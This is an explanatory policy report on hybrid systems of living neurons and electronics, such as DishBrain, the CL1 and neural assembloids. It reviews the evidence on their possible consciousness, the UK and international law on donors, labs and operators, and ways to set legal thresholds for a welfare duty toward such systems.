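# Who should be responsible for the welfare of conscious hybrid systems, and how regulators could assign the duty

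## What hybrid systems are and what it would mean for one to be conscious

A hybrid system is an engineered system in which living neural tissue works with electronics, a robot body or an animal's nervous system. Researchers build these systems to study how neurons learn, to test drugs and, more recently, to compute. Much of the tissue comes from human stem cells. Nobody has shown that any current hybrid system is conscious. If one were, someone would have to look after it, but current law makes no one responsible for the welfare of the tissue itself. To assign that duty, a regulator needs to know what these systems are, what their makers have shown they can do, and what would count as a reason to think one feels anything.

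### How a biocomputer works

A biocomputer consists of living neurons on an electrode chip, which a computer uses to stimulate the neurons and read their activity to perform a task. The neurons are usually grown from induced pluripotent stem cells. To make these, a technician takes ordinary cells from a donor, often skin cells, and reprograms them into an embryo-like state from which they can become almost any tissue. Chemical signals then guide them to become cortical neurons, the type found in the brain's outer layer. The technician spreads the neurons over a multielectrode array, a chip with a grid of tiny electrodes, and keeps them warm and fed. Over several weeks, the neurons connect to one another and begin to fire on their own.

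Each electrode can deliver a pulse that makes nearby neurons fire and can detect the voltage change when they do. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit in which a computer turns information into pulses, the electrodes record the neurons' response, the computer translates that response into an action, and the action's result determines the next pulses. Engineers call this a closed loop and the returning signal feedback. Feedback can change the culture because connections between neurons strengthen or weaken depending on when the cells fire.

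The best-known example is DishBrain. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team connected cultures of mouse or human neurons to a simulation of the arcade game Pong. The team put 800,000 mouse cells on each chip, and press accounts usually give that figure for DishBrain, but the human cultures started from about a million cells, or from 100,000 neurons plus supporting cells when the team used a faster method. Pulses at eight electrodes indicated the ball's position. Firing in one region of the chip moved the paddle up, and firing in another moved it down. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same brief, regular burst. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

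The team relied on the free energy principle rather than rewarding the cells with food or drugs. According to this theory, self-organising systems tend towards states that make their input less surprising. If it holds for neurons in a dish, predictable input after a hit and random input after a miss should be enough to shift their firing towards hits.

### What the learning results show

Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen, over 399 sessions. Rallies grew longer when mouse or human neurons played, but not on chips that held only culture fluid, in runs where random noise drove the paddle, or with living cultures that received no information about the ball. The team varied the feedback in a further 486 sessions, and cultures that received the ball's position but no feedback did not improve. This is decent evidence that the change came from the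 cells and depended on feedback. The change was also short-lived. The team did not robustly find learning from one session to the next, and the cultures "appeared to relearn associations with each new session".

The word "sentience" in the title drew more criticism than the data. The team defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a definition that something could meet without feeling anything. Thirty scientists objected in the same journal, and their letter, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, reported a "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community". The DishBrain team replied in Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, that they had meant the word in a deflationary, technical sense, and proposed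 that future papers include glossaries. A regulator can accept that explanation. The Pong result is not evidence of sentience in the sense that matters for welfare.

DishBrain's commercial successor is the CL1, a self-contained unit that holds the chip, the computer and the life support. Its maker, the Australian company Cortical Labs, advertises that the unit keeps neurons alive for up to six months. Customers can buy a unit or run code on one through a web browser, which Notebookcheck reported costs $300 a week. Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells* reported 120 units at the company's Melbourne site and plans for about 1,000 in Singapore.

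An experiment run from Dresden gives the clearest picture of what a remote customer can do with a CL1. In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) used a culture of about 800,000 neurons in Melbourne to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They shrank each image to sixteen pixels, one for each input electrode, recorded how the neurons responded, and trained ordinary software to sort the responses. They then switched on feedback, consisting of patterns of pulses they call reward and punishment. The best session reached 95.6% accuracy. This is weak evidence of learning, because the best score before any feedback was already 91.9%, and the four other combinations of encoding and decoding scored lower with feedback than without it. The team had only one culture and ran 55 sessions with the best combination.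 With four digits, accuracy fell to 50.6%, where guessing would give 25%.

*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for learning, because the team held the software fixed during each trial, so any improvement had to come from the cells. The cultures steered a simulated agent across a six-by-six grid towards food, using a signal for the direction of its smell. The team tried 1,296 stimulation settings on 26 cultures and ended with twelve that gave consistent learning. Under the best settings, the agent's moves matched the signal more closely from one episode to the next. This improvement did not appear when the team used chips without cells or scrambled the map from firing to movement. Cortical Labs staff co-wrote this preprint, and the analysis concentrates on the highest-scoring settings, so it is better evidence that cultures can learn than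 that they learn readily. The team avoids describing the result as memory.

The company's February 2026 demonstration with the shooting game Doom adds little evidence about whether the cells can feel. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip* reported that roughly 200,000 cells played it "not very well". Even far more impressive learning of this kind would not settle the question, since a spam filter also improves with feedback.

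### Other kinds of hybrid system

The cultures in DishBrain and the Dresden experiment are flat layers. A neural organoid is a small three-dimensional culture, grown from stem cells, that organises itself into tissue resembling part of a brain. The company FinalSpark rents out remote access to spheres of human neurons. According to the Dresden group's survey, its system has four electrode arrays that each hold four organoids, and the organoids live for two to twelve weeks.

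An assembloid is two or more organoids joined so that they form working connections. The 2025 Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* describes assembloids in which stimulating one part sends a signal through the others in sequence. Most current assembloids join two to four types of organoid, and presenters at the conference saw nothing to prevent larger ones.

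Researchers also transplant human organoids into animals, mostly rodents, with some preliminary work in other primates. The transplanted tissue gains a blood supply and connects to the host's neural circuits. In some experiments, the human neurons respond when the animal sees or feels something. Unlike an organoid in a dish, the host already has a claim to protection as an animal.

Biohybrid robots are the oldest of these systems. In 2000 a team connected neurons from a lamprey, an eel-like fish, to a mobile robot, and later groups used cultured rat neurons to move pens across paper. The link between neural activity and movement can be simple. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* describes robots whose wheels turn faster as the neurons fire more often.

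### Consciousness, sentience and welfare

Consciousness here means having any subjective experience, however dim. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. A being could in principle be conscious without being sentient, if none of its experiences felt good or bad to it. Welfare is how well or badly a being's life goes for that being. A welfare duty is a legal obligation to protect a system's welfare, as distinct from protecting donors, users or the public. The duty-holder is the person or organisation legally responsible for meeting that obligation.

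A hybrid system's welfare depends on what it feels, if anything, and is easy to confuse with the health of its cells. Cortical Labs says that it continuously monitors "neural health and performance", and it no doubt does, because it can't make money from dead neurons. But a culture with healthy cells could still be in constant distress, if it can feel anything, and cells can die without causing any suffering if the culture feels nothing.

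A being has moral status if its interests count. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) uses the philosophers' term "moral patient" for a being that matters for its own sake. It argues that sentience is enough to make a being a moral patient, because suffering goes against the interests of whoever suffers and we owe it to such beings to reduce it where we can. On that view, consciousness matters because it is the main ingredient of sentience. Being a moral patient does not settle what others owe it. Most people think that humans and many animals are both moral patients, but that we may treat them differently.

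Legal status, meaning the rights, duties or protections the law attaches to something, is a separate matter. A company can own property and sue even though it feels nothing. Most countries treat dogs, which can suffer, as property but protect them with cruelty laws. So a legislature could impose a welfare duty towards a hybrid system without making it a legal person, and before anyone had settled its moral status.

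### The evidence on organoids

According to the 2025 Asilomar Conference report, the largest organoids now contain one to two million neurons, comparable to a bee's brain. A human brain has nearly 90 billion. Organoids lack blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients reach only a few millimetres in, which limits their size. Some have lived for nearly two years. Reported neuron counts can be unreliable, however. The Dresden group put the CL1's count at about eight million in its April 2026 survey but at 800,000 in its July preprint.

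According to the Asilomar report, current organoids are unlikely to be conscious or able to suffer, mostly for anatomical reasons. They lack connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Many neuroscientists think these connections are essential to consciousness in mammals. Unless transplanted, organoids also have no sense organs, no means of acting on the world and no internal bodily state to regulate. One participant added that nervous systems evolved to carry internal representations that guide behaviour, and that this takes far more than an organoid has. The report is a writer's synthesis of talks and discussions and does not attribute remarks to speakers, so it does not show how many participants shared these views.

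These are good reasons for an organoid alone in a dish, but they are weaker for hybrid systems, because engineers build hybrids to supply some of what is missing. Electrodes provide an input and an output, and a robot provides crude senses and wheels. An assembloid that joined thalamic to cortical tissue would supply part of the missing connection. It is hard to say how much these additions matter. The DishBrain team described their stimulation as much coarser than what even simple organisms receive, and their single layer of cells as far simpler in its wiring than a small animal's brain.

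Researchers increasingly regard honeybees as possibly sentient, although a honeybee has no thalamus or cortex and has fewer neurons than some complex organoids. If bees feel, then a system can feel without the mammalian connections, and a low neuron count is not a safe reason to rule out sentience in organoids either. The comparison does not make organoids as likely as bees to be sentient. A bee's neurons form an evolved brain attached to eyes, wings and a gut, and researchers can test its behaviour. An organoid of the same size has no such brain or body, and no behaviour to test.

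Researchers do not agree on a theory of consciousness, so theory does not settle whether a hybrid system is conscious. *Brain Organoid Computing* (2025) names integrated information theory as the only widely acknowledged theory that would count brain organoids as conscious to some degree. On that theory, a system is conscious to the degree that its parts form a unified whole, so many simple things also count as conscious, which critics consider a flaw. Even if the theory were right, a slightly conscious organoid need not be sentient. Recordings do not help much either. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* points to organoid activity that resembles an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity taken from the scalp, but an EEG also shows activity in people under deep anaesthesia.

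Consciousness in today's organoids is therefore improbable, but no existing test can rule it out. Several participants at Asilomar wanted systematic monitoring to begin now. They also wanted review triggers, which are measurable features, such as size or a kind of activity, that would make ethical review compulsory.

### An invented case

Suppose a university lab uses a public research grant to grow an assembloid of two million neurons from a tissue bank's donor cells. A company then mounts the assembloid on a chip, keeps it alive and sells remote access to it. A customer in another country rents it by the week and trains it on a task. The company is the operator, meaning the organisation that keeps the tissue alive and controls access to it, whether or not it made the tissue. The customer is the user, meaning whoever runs tasks on an operator's system.

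The case is fictional, but only the assembloid goes much beyond current practice. The Dresden team has already trained a flat culture in Melbourne from Germany. Nobody knows whether the assembloid feels anything, and there is no accepted way to find out. The lab knows how the tissue was built and which brain regions it resembles. The company can change its nutrients, refuse a customer or switch off the life support. The user chooses the pulses, including those sent after a wrong answer, and never sees the dish. The funder set its conditions when it awarded the grant, before the company was involved. The donor gave cells to the bank years earlier and has not heard of the lab, the company, the user or the funder.

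## Finding what existing law already requires, and of whom

Suppose that everyone in the invented case except the customer is in England. The tissue bank, the university lab and the company already have legal duties, and a regulator needs to know them before adding another. These duties are strictest when the cells have just left the donor and become less strict as the tissue comes to resemble part of a brain.

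### The donor and the bank

The donor is a living adult who once gave a skin sample. The *Human Tissue Act 2004*, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, regulates "relevant material" from a human body, meaning anything other than eggs and sperm that consists of or includes human cells. The Act's regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, says in its guidance, *Relevant material under the Human Tissue Act 2004*, that a sample qualifies if it contains even one cell that came from a body.

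Anyone who stores or uses such material for research into the human body normally needs the donor's consent, but the *Human Tissue Act 2004* lets researchers store a living person's tissue without it for some projects, broadly those that have ethical approval and in which the researcher cannot identify the donor. The bank also needs a storage licence from the Authority. According to the Medical Research Council (MRC, 2021), the Authority does not license the use of tissue in research or approve individual projects, so it can check how the bank keeps the cells but has no say in what the lab makes from them. If a company commits an offence under the Act through a director's consent or neglect, the director is guilty too.

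The consent itself is usually vague. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that advises on ethics in medicine and biology, found in *Neural organoids* (2026) that the UK has no standard consent form for organoid research. It also found that banks tend to ask for generic consent, which covers a wide range of unnamed future projects. The council pointed out that even a few years ago donors could hardly have foreseen biocomputing. Donors can in theory withdraw consent, but this may have no effect once a lab has turned their cells into a cell line, a self-renewing stock that can supply experiments indefinitely.

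Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2024), in *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, suggest a way for donor law to protect the tissue as well. If an organoid could suffer, a donor who agreed to harmful research on it would be agreeing to harm a third party, and the right to decide about one's own body may not cover that. On this argument, consent would be valid only if the organoid's welfare were protected. This ingenious proposal is not current law, and regulators would have nothing to enforce until someone showed that an organoid has welfare to protect.

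### Why the Human Tissue Act does not cover the assembloid

Under section 54(7) of the *Human Tissue Act 2004*, material does not count as coming from a human body if someone created it outside the body. The Human Tissue Authority applies this even to cells that have merely divided in a dish. The donor's original skin cells are therefore relevant material, and the first cells that grow from them in culture are not. The stem cells, the neurons and the finished assembloid all fall outside the Act. (The Nuffield Council cites section 53(2) for this exclusion, but that subsection deals with embryos, hair and nails.)

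Parliament left organoids unprotected unintentionally. It passed the Human Tissue Act in 2004, before anyone had made a neural organoid, in response to scandals in which hospitals had kept patients' organs without proper consent. The Act was meant to give people control over material removed from their bodies, and cultures grown later from that material did not raise the same problem.

Britain has another set of rules for tissue from embryos. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority regulates research on embryos but not on the stem cell lines that researchers derive from them, as three UK regulators explain in *Regulating human embryonic stem cell lines for human application*. A steering committee at the UK Stem Cell Bank approves research on those lines. According to the MRC's *Code of Practice* (2010), the committee does not oversee induced pluripotent lines, the kind in the invented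 case, to the same degree. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes compliance with the bank's system as voluntary, although the code describes it as a condition of embryo research licences. So a lab could grow two identical assembloids, one from an embryonic line and one from skin, and only the first would need the committee's approval. The rules differ because of concerns about embryos, not because of what either assembloid might feel.

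UK law does cover some cultured cells. The Authority's list in *Material covered by the Human Tissue (Quality and Safety for Human Application) Regulations 2007* includes cell lines intended as starting material for certain advanced medicines. The law still covers these cells after they have been cultured because a patient may eventually receive them. A legislature could do the same for cells that might be part of a sentient system, but it would need a different reason.

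### The lab, the animal and the company

No UK statute specifically governs growing the assembloid. The lab must follow its grant conditions and general law, such as workplace safety law. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics found that ethical decisions beyond these requirements fall to local research ethics committees, tissue banks and funders, and that the people making them do not always feel confident doing so. Researchers need not register basic research with their own institution, so the university in the invented case might not know that it had an assembloid of two million neurons.

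If the lab transplanted an assembloid into a rat, the work would need licences under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, which protects living vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses. The Home Office's *Animals Containing Human Material Final Guidance* (2016) adds that some projects need referral to a national expert body. These rules exist to protect the rat, and might protect the human tissue only incidentally, if whatever hurt the tissue also hurt its host. Kataoka and colleagues think consciousness would probably appear first in transplants, because organoids mature further inside an animal than in a dish, but they note that researchers often overlook the welfare of the transplanted tissue.

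Next, the company acquires the assembloid and puts it to work. Kataoka and colleagues describe organoids as the property of researchers and their institutions rather than of the donor. The company must honour its contract with the customer, and the customer must pay, but neither owes the assembloid anything. Selling computing time is not among the seven purposes that the Human Tissue Authority lists as requiring consent, and the assembloid is no longer relevant material in any case.

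The donor has little claim at this stage either. Consent forms sometimes rule out any share in later profits. Luo and Xie (2025), in *Cerebral organoids and organoid intelligence*, object that research treats donation as a single act and neglects the donor's interest in data and commercial use. Reforms along those lines would be fairer to donors but would not make anyone look after the tissue.

Patent law is the one part of commercial law in which an organoid's suffering might matter. Inventors can patent organoids made from induced pluripotent cells, but European law refuses patents where commercial use would offend public policy or morality. *Ethical, legal and social aspects of human cerebral organoids and their governance* (Pichl, Ranisch and colleagues, 2023) reports an argument that this rule could bar patents on some uses of a future organoid able to suffer. A refusal would deny a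 company its monopoly, but the company and its competitors could still run the system.

### The Nuffield Council's case for waiting

The Nuffield Council's report comes from a working group of eight lawyers, scientists and ethicists, chaired by the law professor Emily Jackson. Jackson said the group had "a relatively blank canvas". In May 2026 it concluded that amending primary legislation to cover neural organoids would be "premature" and disproportionate.

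Its main reason was that today's organoids lack the biological complexity that might indicate a capacity for sentience. The group regards them as models of brain tissue rather than brains, and it knew of no other evidence that they need statutory protection now. It also worried that, because statutes are slow to write and hard to change, an organoid act could soon be obsolete or could miss a related technology that raised the same problem. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics therefore asked the government to develop flexible ways to regulate new biotechnologies in general, so that ministers could act quickly if the evidence changed.

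It did not recommend leaving the field alone in the meantime. Its proposals include:

- an alliance of tissue banks, regulators, funders and journal editors to write national guidance, which would define sentience for organoids and identify features that may indicate it;
- a log at each research institution, academic or commercial, of every project that develops or uses neural organoids;
- talks on how to collect this information nationally;
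- a review of consent forms, and an update of the Home Office's guidance on human material in animals.

A project that showed any of the features in the guidance would get closer ethical scrutiny but would not have to stop.

The scientific judgement is reasonable and agrees with the Asilomar conference's view of organoids alone in a dish. The monitoring plan is weaker. The council would reconsider legislation if organoids began to show evidence of emerging sentience, but nobody has agreed what would count as evidence, and the alliance that is meant to define it has not yet formed. Reporting at national level would also be voluntary. The council concedes that, without legislation, there is no obvious organisation to host a central register and nobody can compel anyone to contribute. A company could therefore withhold findings that would help show whether companies need regulating.

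Parliament could close that gap with a short law that only required operators to register their systems. The absence of sentience is no argument against such a law, since its purpose would be to find out what exists. The council's worry about rigid statutes would still apply, because someone would have to define what to register. The council's own definition, for example, covers three-dimensional tissue that organises itself, including organoids linked to computers. Cortical Labs grows the neurons in its CL1 as a flat layer, so guidance based on that definition could miss the best-known biocomputer on the market.

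### Tissue and access across borders

UK tissue banks receive requests from researchers abroad, sometimes in countries where animal welfare standards are lower or unknown. Banks told the Nuffield Council on Bioethics that they may feel unable to refuse requests for that reason. The council recommended refusing if the intended use would be unlawful in the UK or fall short of accepted UK ethical standards.

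UK law already regulates experiments that transplant cells into animals, so a bank has definite rules to apply to them. It has much less to apply to an organoid in a dish, because no UK statute forbids any particular use of one, and the proposed guidance is meant to supply the accepted ethical standards. A bank also has to rely on what the applicant tells it, and has little means of checking what happens to the cells years later.

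The recommendation does not apply to the invented case. The bank sent its cells to an English university, and the assembloid never left the country, so export rules do not cover it. The customer has access from abroad, choosing the pulses that the company's equipment delivers. A regulator who wanted to control that access would have to write conditions for the company.

Tissue can also move to countries with weaker rules. Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* that differences between national standards encourage people to choose permissive countries. The paper reports the consensus of a working group that met in Singapore, and one of its lead authors, Brett Kagan, also led the DishBrain study. The paper calls for countries to harmonise their standards but leaves open whether to do so through statute or non-binding guidance.

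### The stem cell society's guidelines

The International Society for Stem Cell Research, a professional body, publishes the guidelines that come closest to a common international standard. They are not law, but a funder, journal or university can require researchers to follow them.

The guidelines sort projects by how much review they need. As Pichl and colleagues explain, the society split its lowest category in two. Category 1A projects are exempt from specialised oversight. Researchers report category 1B projects to an oversight body but do not normally need its approval. Category 2 projects, which include much research on human embryos, need specialised review and approval before they begin. Category 3 is for work that researchers should not do, either for now or at all.

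All organoid research falls into category 1A. The society updated its guidelines in 2025, mainly to deal with embryo models. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the guidelines find no current evidence of consciousness or pain perception in organoids, but tell researchers to watch for ethical issues as organoids mature for longer or as researchers join several together. The assembloid in the invented case is one of these joined systems, but it would still be exempt from specialised review. The lab would still need the ordinary approvals for using donated cells, which concern the donor.

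### How other countries compare

Germany's Embryo Protection Act makes it a crime to create embryos for research, and its Stem Cell Act allows researchers to import and use only embryonic stem cell lines derived before May 2007, with a licence for each project. Neither law restricts organoids grown from reprogrammed skin cells. The Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, considers existing law adequate for organoids in a dish, but advises monitoring and specialised ethics review for transplants into animals' brains.

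A German legislature that wanted to impose a welfare duty for organoids would face an obstacle that Britain does not have. Germany's constitution protects the freedom of science, and the state can limit that freedom only to protect something else of constitutional rank. The constitution gives that rank to animal protection but not to the protection of organoids. Pichl and colleagues report one legal scholar's conclusion that protecting organoids for their own sake, as the law protects animals, would require a constitutional amendment.

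In the United States, the rules depend largely on who funds the research. Federally funded researchers must follow the National Institutes of Health's rules on consent and on which embryonic stem cell lines they may use, and their institutions review the work. Federal law leaves organoids from induced pluripotent stem cells largely unregulated, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. State laws vary, and private money can pay for work that the federal government will not fund. The university lab in the invented case would therefore have more rules to follow in America than the company that took over its assembloid, although the company keeps the tissue alive and trains it.

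Of the written rules compared here, China's come closest to treating the condition of the tissue itself as a concern. In April 2025, a subcommittee of its national science ethics committee issued guidelines on human organoids, which the Nuffield Council believes are the first anywhere to deal specifically with organoid research. They call for ethics committees with relevant expertise, new consent from donors when research takes an unexpected turn, and several methods of monitoring neural organoids for signs of consciousness, including EEG.

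How much these ethical guidelines require is less clear. Ishida and colleagues describe them as mandating real-time EEG monitoring and capping complexity. The Nuffield Council, which relied on the same English-language commentary, reports that the commentary found no quantitative thresholds, such as a limit on the share of human cells in an animal. Without a number, each committee has to choose its own cap. EEG is also a poor guide to consciousness. And the guidelines are not a statute, so their force depends on the institutions that apply them.

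Japan regulates related activities. Its Act on the Safety of Regenerative Medicine binds those who give cell treatments to patients, and government guidelines on research with human participants and their samples call for consent and committee review. Ishida and colleagues, several of whom work in Japan, call China's guidelines the first national framework for brain organoids, which implies that Japan had none in April 2025.

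Australia's rules matter because Cortical Labs keeps its biocomputers in Melbourne. Organoid research in Australia comes under the National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research. Institutions must follow the Statement to receive national medical research funding, but it is not a statute that binds every company. It covers donors' consent and the handling of their samples but sets no research limits based on an organoid's own well-being.

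Classification is part of the problem in all these countries. Ishida and colleagues observe that lawmakers wrote the existing rules for human subjects, animals, human tissue or inanimate research materials, and that organoids do not fit neatly into any of these categories. Human rights law would apply to an organoid classified as a human subject, whereas classifying it as tissue requires little beyond the donor's consent.

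### AI statutes

A biocomputer does tasks that people usually give to software, so a regulator might look for a duty in AI law. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI statute in force, places duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems, to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It could well apply to the invented company if the customer were in the EU. The Act defines an AI system as "machine-based", and the European Commission's 2025 guidance on that definition includes biological systems that provide computing capacity.

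But the Act protects people from the system. If the company used the assembloid to screen job applicants, it might owe duties to the applicants but would owe none to the assembloid. AI statutes elsewhere aim to protect people or promote the industry, and some American states have barred AI from legal personhood. None of the main AI statutes creates a welfare duty towards the system itself. They may not settle who is responsible for harm to people either. Ishida and colleagues say it remains unclear who would be liable if an organoid joined to AI caused harm.

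### The duties in the invented case

The table shows the legal position in England, with a transplant added as a variation. No one owes the assembloid a duty for its own sake at any stage.

| Stage | Rule | Responsible party | Whose interests the rule protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor gives skin cells | Human Tissue Act 2004: consent (binding) | Whoever stores or uses the cells | The donor |
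| The bank stores the cells | Human Tissue Authority licence (binding) | The bank | The donor and public trust |
| The lab makes a cell line and grows the assembloid | Grant conditions (binding by contract); stem cell society's guidelines (advisory) | The lab and its university | The donor, the funder and the public |
| Variation: the lab transplants an assembloid into a rat | Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 (binding); Home Office guidance on human material | The licence-holders | The rat |
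| The company acquires and runs the assembloid | Property, contract and patent law (binding) | The company | The company, its customers and its competitors |
| The customer trains it from abroad | The rental contract (binding); AI law in some countries | The company and the customer | The two parties, and people whom the output affects |

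## Deciding which systems the duty covers

A legislature creating a welfare duty would first have to say which hybrid systems it covers. A system could suffer without protection if the rule is too narrow, but if it is too broad, labs will spend money caring for cells that feel nothing, and patients may wait longer for treatments. People who favour precaution usually consider it worse to leave a system unprotected. Emily Jackson (2024), in *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*, reports the philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki's objection that this ranking needs its own argument.

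### Where to set the threshold

The rule with the highest standard of evidence would apply the duty only after scientists had proved that a system was conscious, so nobody would be burdened before there was someone to protect. Koplin and Savulescu (2019) argue in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* that the ordinary rules for stem cell research are enough for organoids that are not conscious, because an organoid without experiences cannot suffer.

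That may be the right place for a moral line, but a regulator has no way to tell when a system has crossed it. Scientists judge whether people are conscious largely by asking them. In animals, they look for behaviour such as dosing themselves with a painkiller when injured. An organoid in a dish can't answer questions or behave in such ways, so a law that required proof of consciousness would in practice create no duty. Jackson adds that if ignorance excuses people from protecting organoids, they have a reason not to learn more. Koplin and Savulescu avoid the problem by extending their restrictions to organoids that could plausibly be conscious.

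In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2025) proposes asking whether a system is a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither, instead of whether it is sentient. A sentience candidate is a system with a realistic possibility of sentience, based on evidence that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore. There must also be enough evidence to identify what might harm the system and to design precautions, because a duty of care does little good if nobody knows whether a given pulse would please the system, hurt it or have no effect. An investigation priority falls short of candidacy but deserves more research.

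Birch has also proposed a test for organoids, the "brainstem rule". The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and helps control waking and sleep. An organoid would become a sentience candidate if it developed or was connected to a functioning brainstem that regulated its arousal and produced sleep-wake cycles. Birch starts from the consensus that a brain-dead person is not sentient, and observes that current organoids also lack a working brainstem. He hopes that researchers who disagree about the neural basis of sentience can still accept the rule.

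The main objection to this threshold is that "realistic" has no agreed meaning, so two panels could look at the same organoid and disagree. The brainstem rule is more definite, but it is based on the vertebrate brain. A bee has no vertebrate brainstem, and a hybrid system might get its daily rhythm from a computer.

Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, argue that because theories of consciousness disagree, researchers should protect organoids by assuming from the start that they are conscious. They reason that a conscious organoid may come to harm if researchers treat it as if it were not conscious, whereas an organoid that is not conscious loses nothing by being treated as if it were.

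The assumption also replaces an intractable question with the more manageable one of what kinds of experience an organoid could have. The paper compares this to smelling vanilla from a closed box. The smell is good evidence of vanilla ice cream if you already know that the box contains ice cream, but otherwise the box might just as well contain biscuits or perfume. Similarly, an organoid's resemblance to the limbic system, which is involved in emotion, would suggest primitive emotions only if you already took the organoid to be conscious. Niikawa and colleagues' proposal is less sweeping than it first sounds, because it would restrict research only on organoids that could have good or bad experiences.

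The assumption still seems to cover too much. Some philosophers are panpsychists, who think that even the smallest physical things have some form of consciousness, so if disagreement among theories is enough to trigger the assumption, it would extend to amoebas. Niikawa and colleagues reply that nobody needs to apply it where there is no existing ethical dispute. They would also drop it where it caused great harm to others and most theories implied that the thing was not conscious. To apply that last condition, a regulator would have to decide which theories to count.

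Birch's threshold is the most usable of the three for a legal duty because it depends on a finding about evidence, which an operator can challenge far more easily than an assumption. The assumption of consciousness works better as a rule for researchers planning an experiment, who can often choose a simpler organoid without losing much.

### How animal law has dealt with doubt

Britain has already had to decide whether to protect animals that might not feel anything. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 covers vertebrates other than humans. Ministers can extend it by regulations, without a new Act, to "invertebrates of any description", but only if scientific evidence satisfies them that animals of that kind can experience pain or suffering.

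In 2021 Birch led a review for the environment department of the evidence on cephalopods, such as octopuses, and decapods, such as crabs. His team used eight criteria:

- the animal has nociceptors, which are nerve cells that detect damage;
- it has brain regions that combine information from different senses;
- its nociceptors connect to those regions;
- painkillers or anaesthetics change its response to injury;
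- it weighs a threat against a reward;
- it protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound;
- it learns to associate events in ways that go beyond simply getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it;
- it values painkillers when it is injured.

No single criterion was decisive. The team rated its confidence that each group of animals met each criterion, then graded the evidence of sentience by the number met with high confidence. Octopuses met seven, which the team called very strong evidence, and true crabs met five, which it called strong evidence. The team recommended protecting all cephalopods and decapods, including species that scientists had barely studied, because the gaps reflected a lack of research rather than evidence that those species felt nothing.

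*When Should We Protect AI?* (Mikeda, 2026) notes that the review informed the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. That Act counts cephalopods and decapods as animals, but it places duties on government rather than on people who keep these animals. A committee can report on whether ministers have paid proper regard to animals' welfare when making policy, and ministers must respond to Parliament. The 2022 Act did not change the definition of "animal" in the 2006 Act, although the review had also recommended changing it.

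Kataoka and colleagues think that legislatures could in principle extend animal welfare law to sentient organoids. The two usual justifications for that law, protecting animals and respecting the public's feelings about them, would also apply to organoids. In Britain, Parliament would have to pass new legislation to cover human organoids, because ministers can use their existing power only to add invertebrates and the Act's definition of an animal excludes humans.

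A regulator could borrow the review's method of grading several kinds of evidence, but not its list of criteria, because half of them concern behaviour and most organoids have no nociceptors. The anatomical criteria may become easier to meet. Ishida and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment that used assembloids to model the sensory pathways involved in pain. Such an assembloid might have the cell types and connections that the anatomical criteria require, but be incapable of behaviour such as tending a wound.

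### Choosing the review triggers

Experts can't assess every dish of neurons, so a regulator needs cheap measurements to identify which systems to examine more closely. Participants at the 2025 Asilomar Conference proposed that combinations of size, complexity and function trigger a review. Each of the obvious measurements has weaknesses that a company could exploit to avoid review.

The simplest criterion is the number of neurons, which regulators could compare with the number in animals that may be sentient. But neurons in a dish may not be organised like a brain, even if there are as many of them as in a bee. A company could also avoid the duty by keeping each culture just below the limit and wiring several together. A sensible rule would count all the neurons that exchange signals, whether through living connections or electronics. It would also specify how to count them, because published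 counts for the CL1 have differed tenfold.

An organoid's age is a poor guide to its maturity. Koplin and Savulescu assume that an organoid has no consciousness until it resembles the brain of a fetus at 20 weeks, but an organoid that has spent 20 weeks in a dish may not resemble one. According to Ishida and colleagues, current methods do not produce organoids more mature than parts of an early prenatal brain. Other techniques switch on particular genes to turn stem cells into neurons quickly, so a young culture can contain fairly mature cells. An operator could also break up an old organoid, regrow the cells and claim that the new organoid's age should be counted from zero.

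Connections between brain regions are more informative, provided that the rule names the regions. Joining two pieces of cortex adds neurons but doesn't supply the thalamus, brainstem or limbic tissue whose absence makes today's organoids unlikely to feel anything. A rule that counted fused organoids would cover that pair, which probably feels nothing, but would miss a single organoid that contained several kinds of tissue. It would also miss two organoids connected only by electronics.

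Response to stimuli is far too broad a test, because engineers design every biocomputer to respond. Organoids with light-sensitive cells, for example, respond to light. Even a response to a damaging stimulus is not the same as pain, since nerves can detect damage without any feeling. Software can also imitate signs of consciousness. Mikeda describes this "gaming problem" in AI systems trained on human writing. An engineer could create the same problem in a hybrid system by attaching a language model to a neuron culture and having it turn the culture's firing into sentences about pain. The sentences would come from the model's training and would not show that the neurons felt anything.

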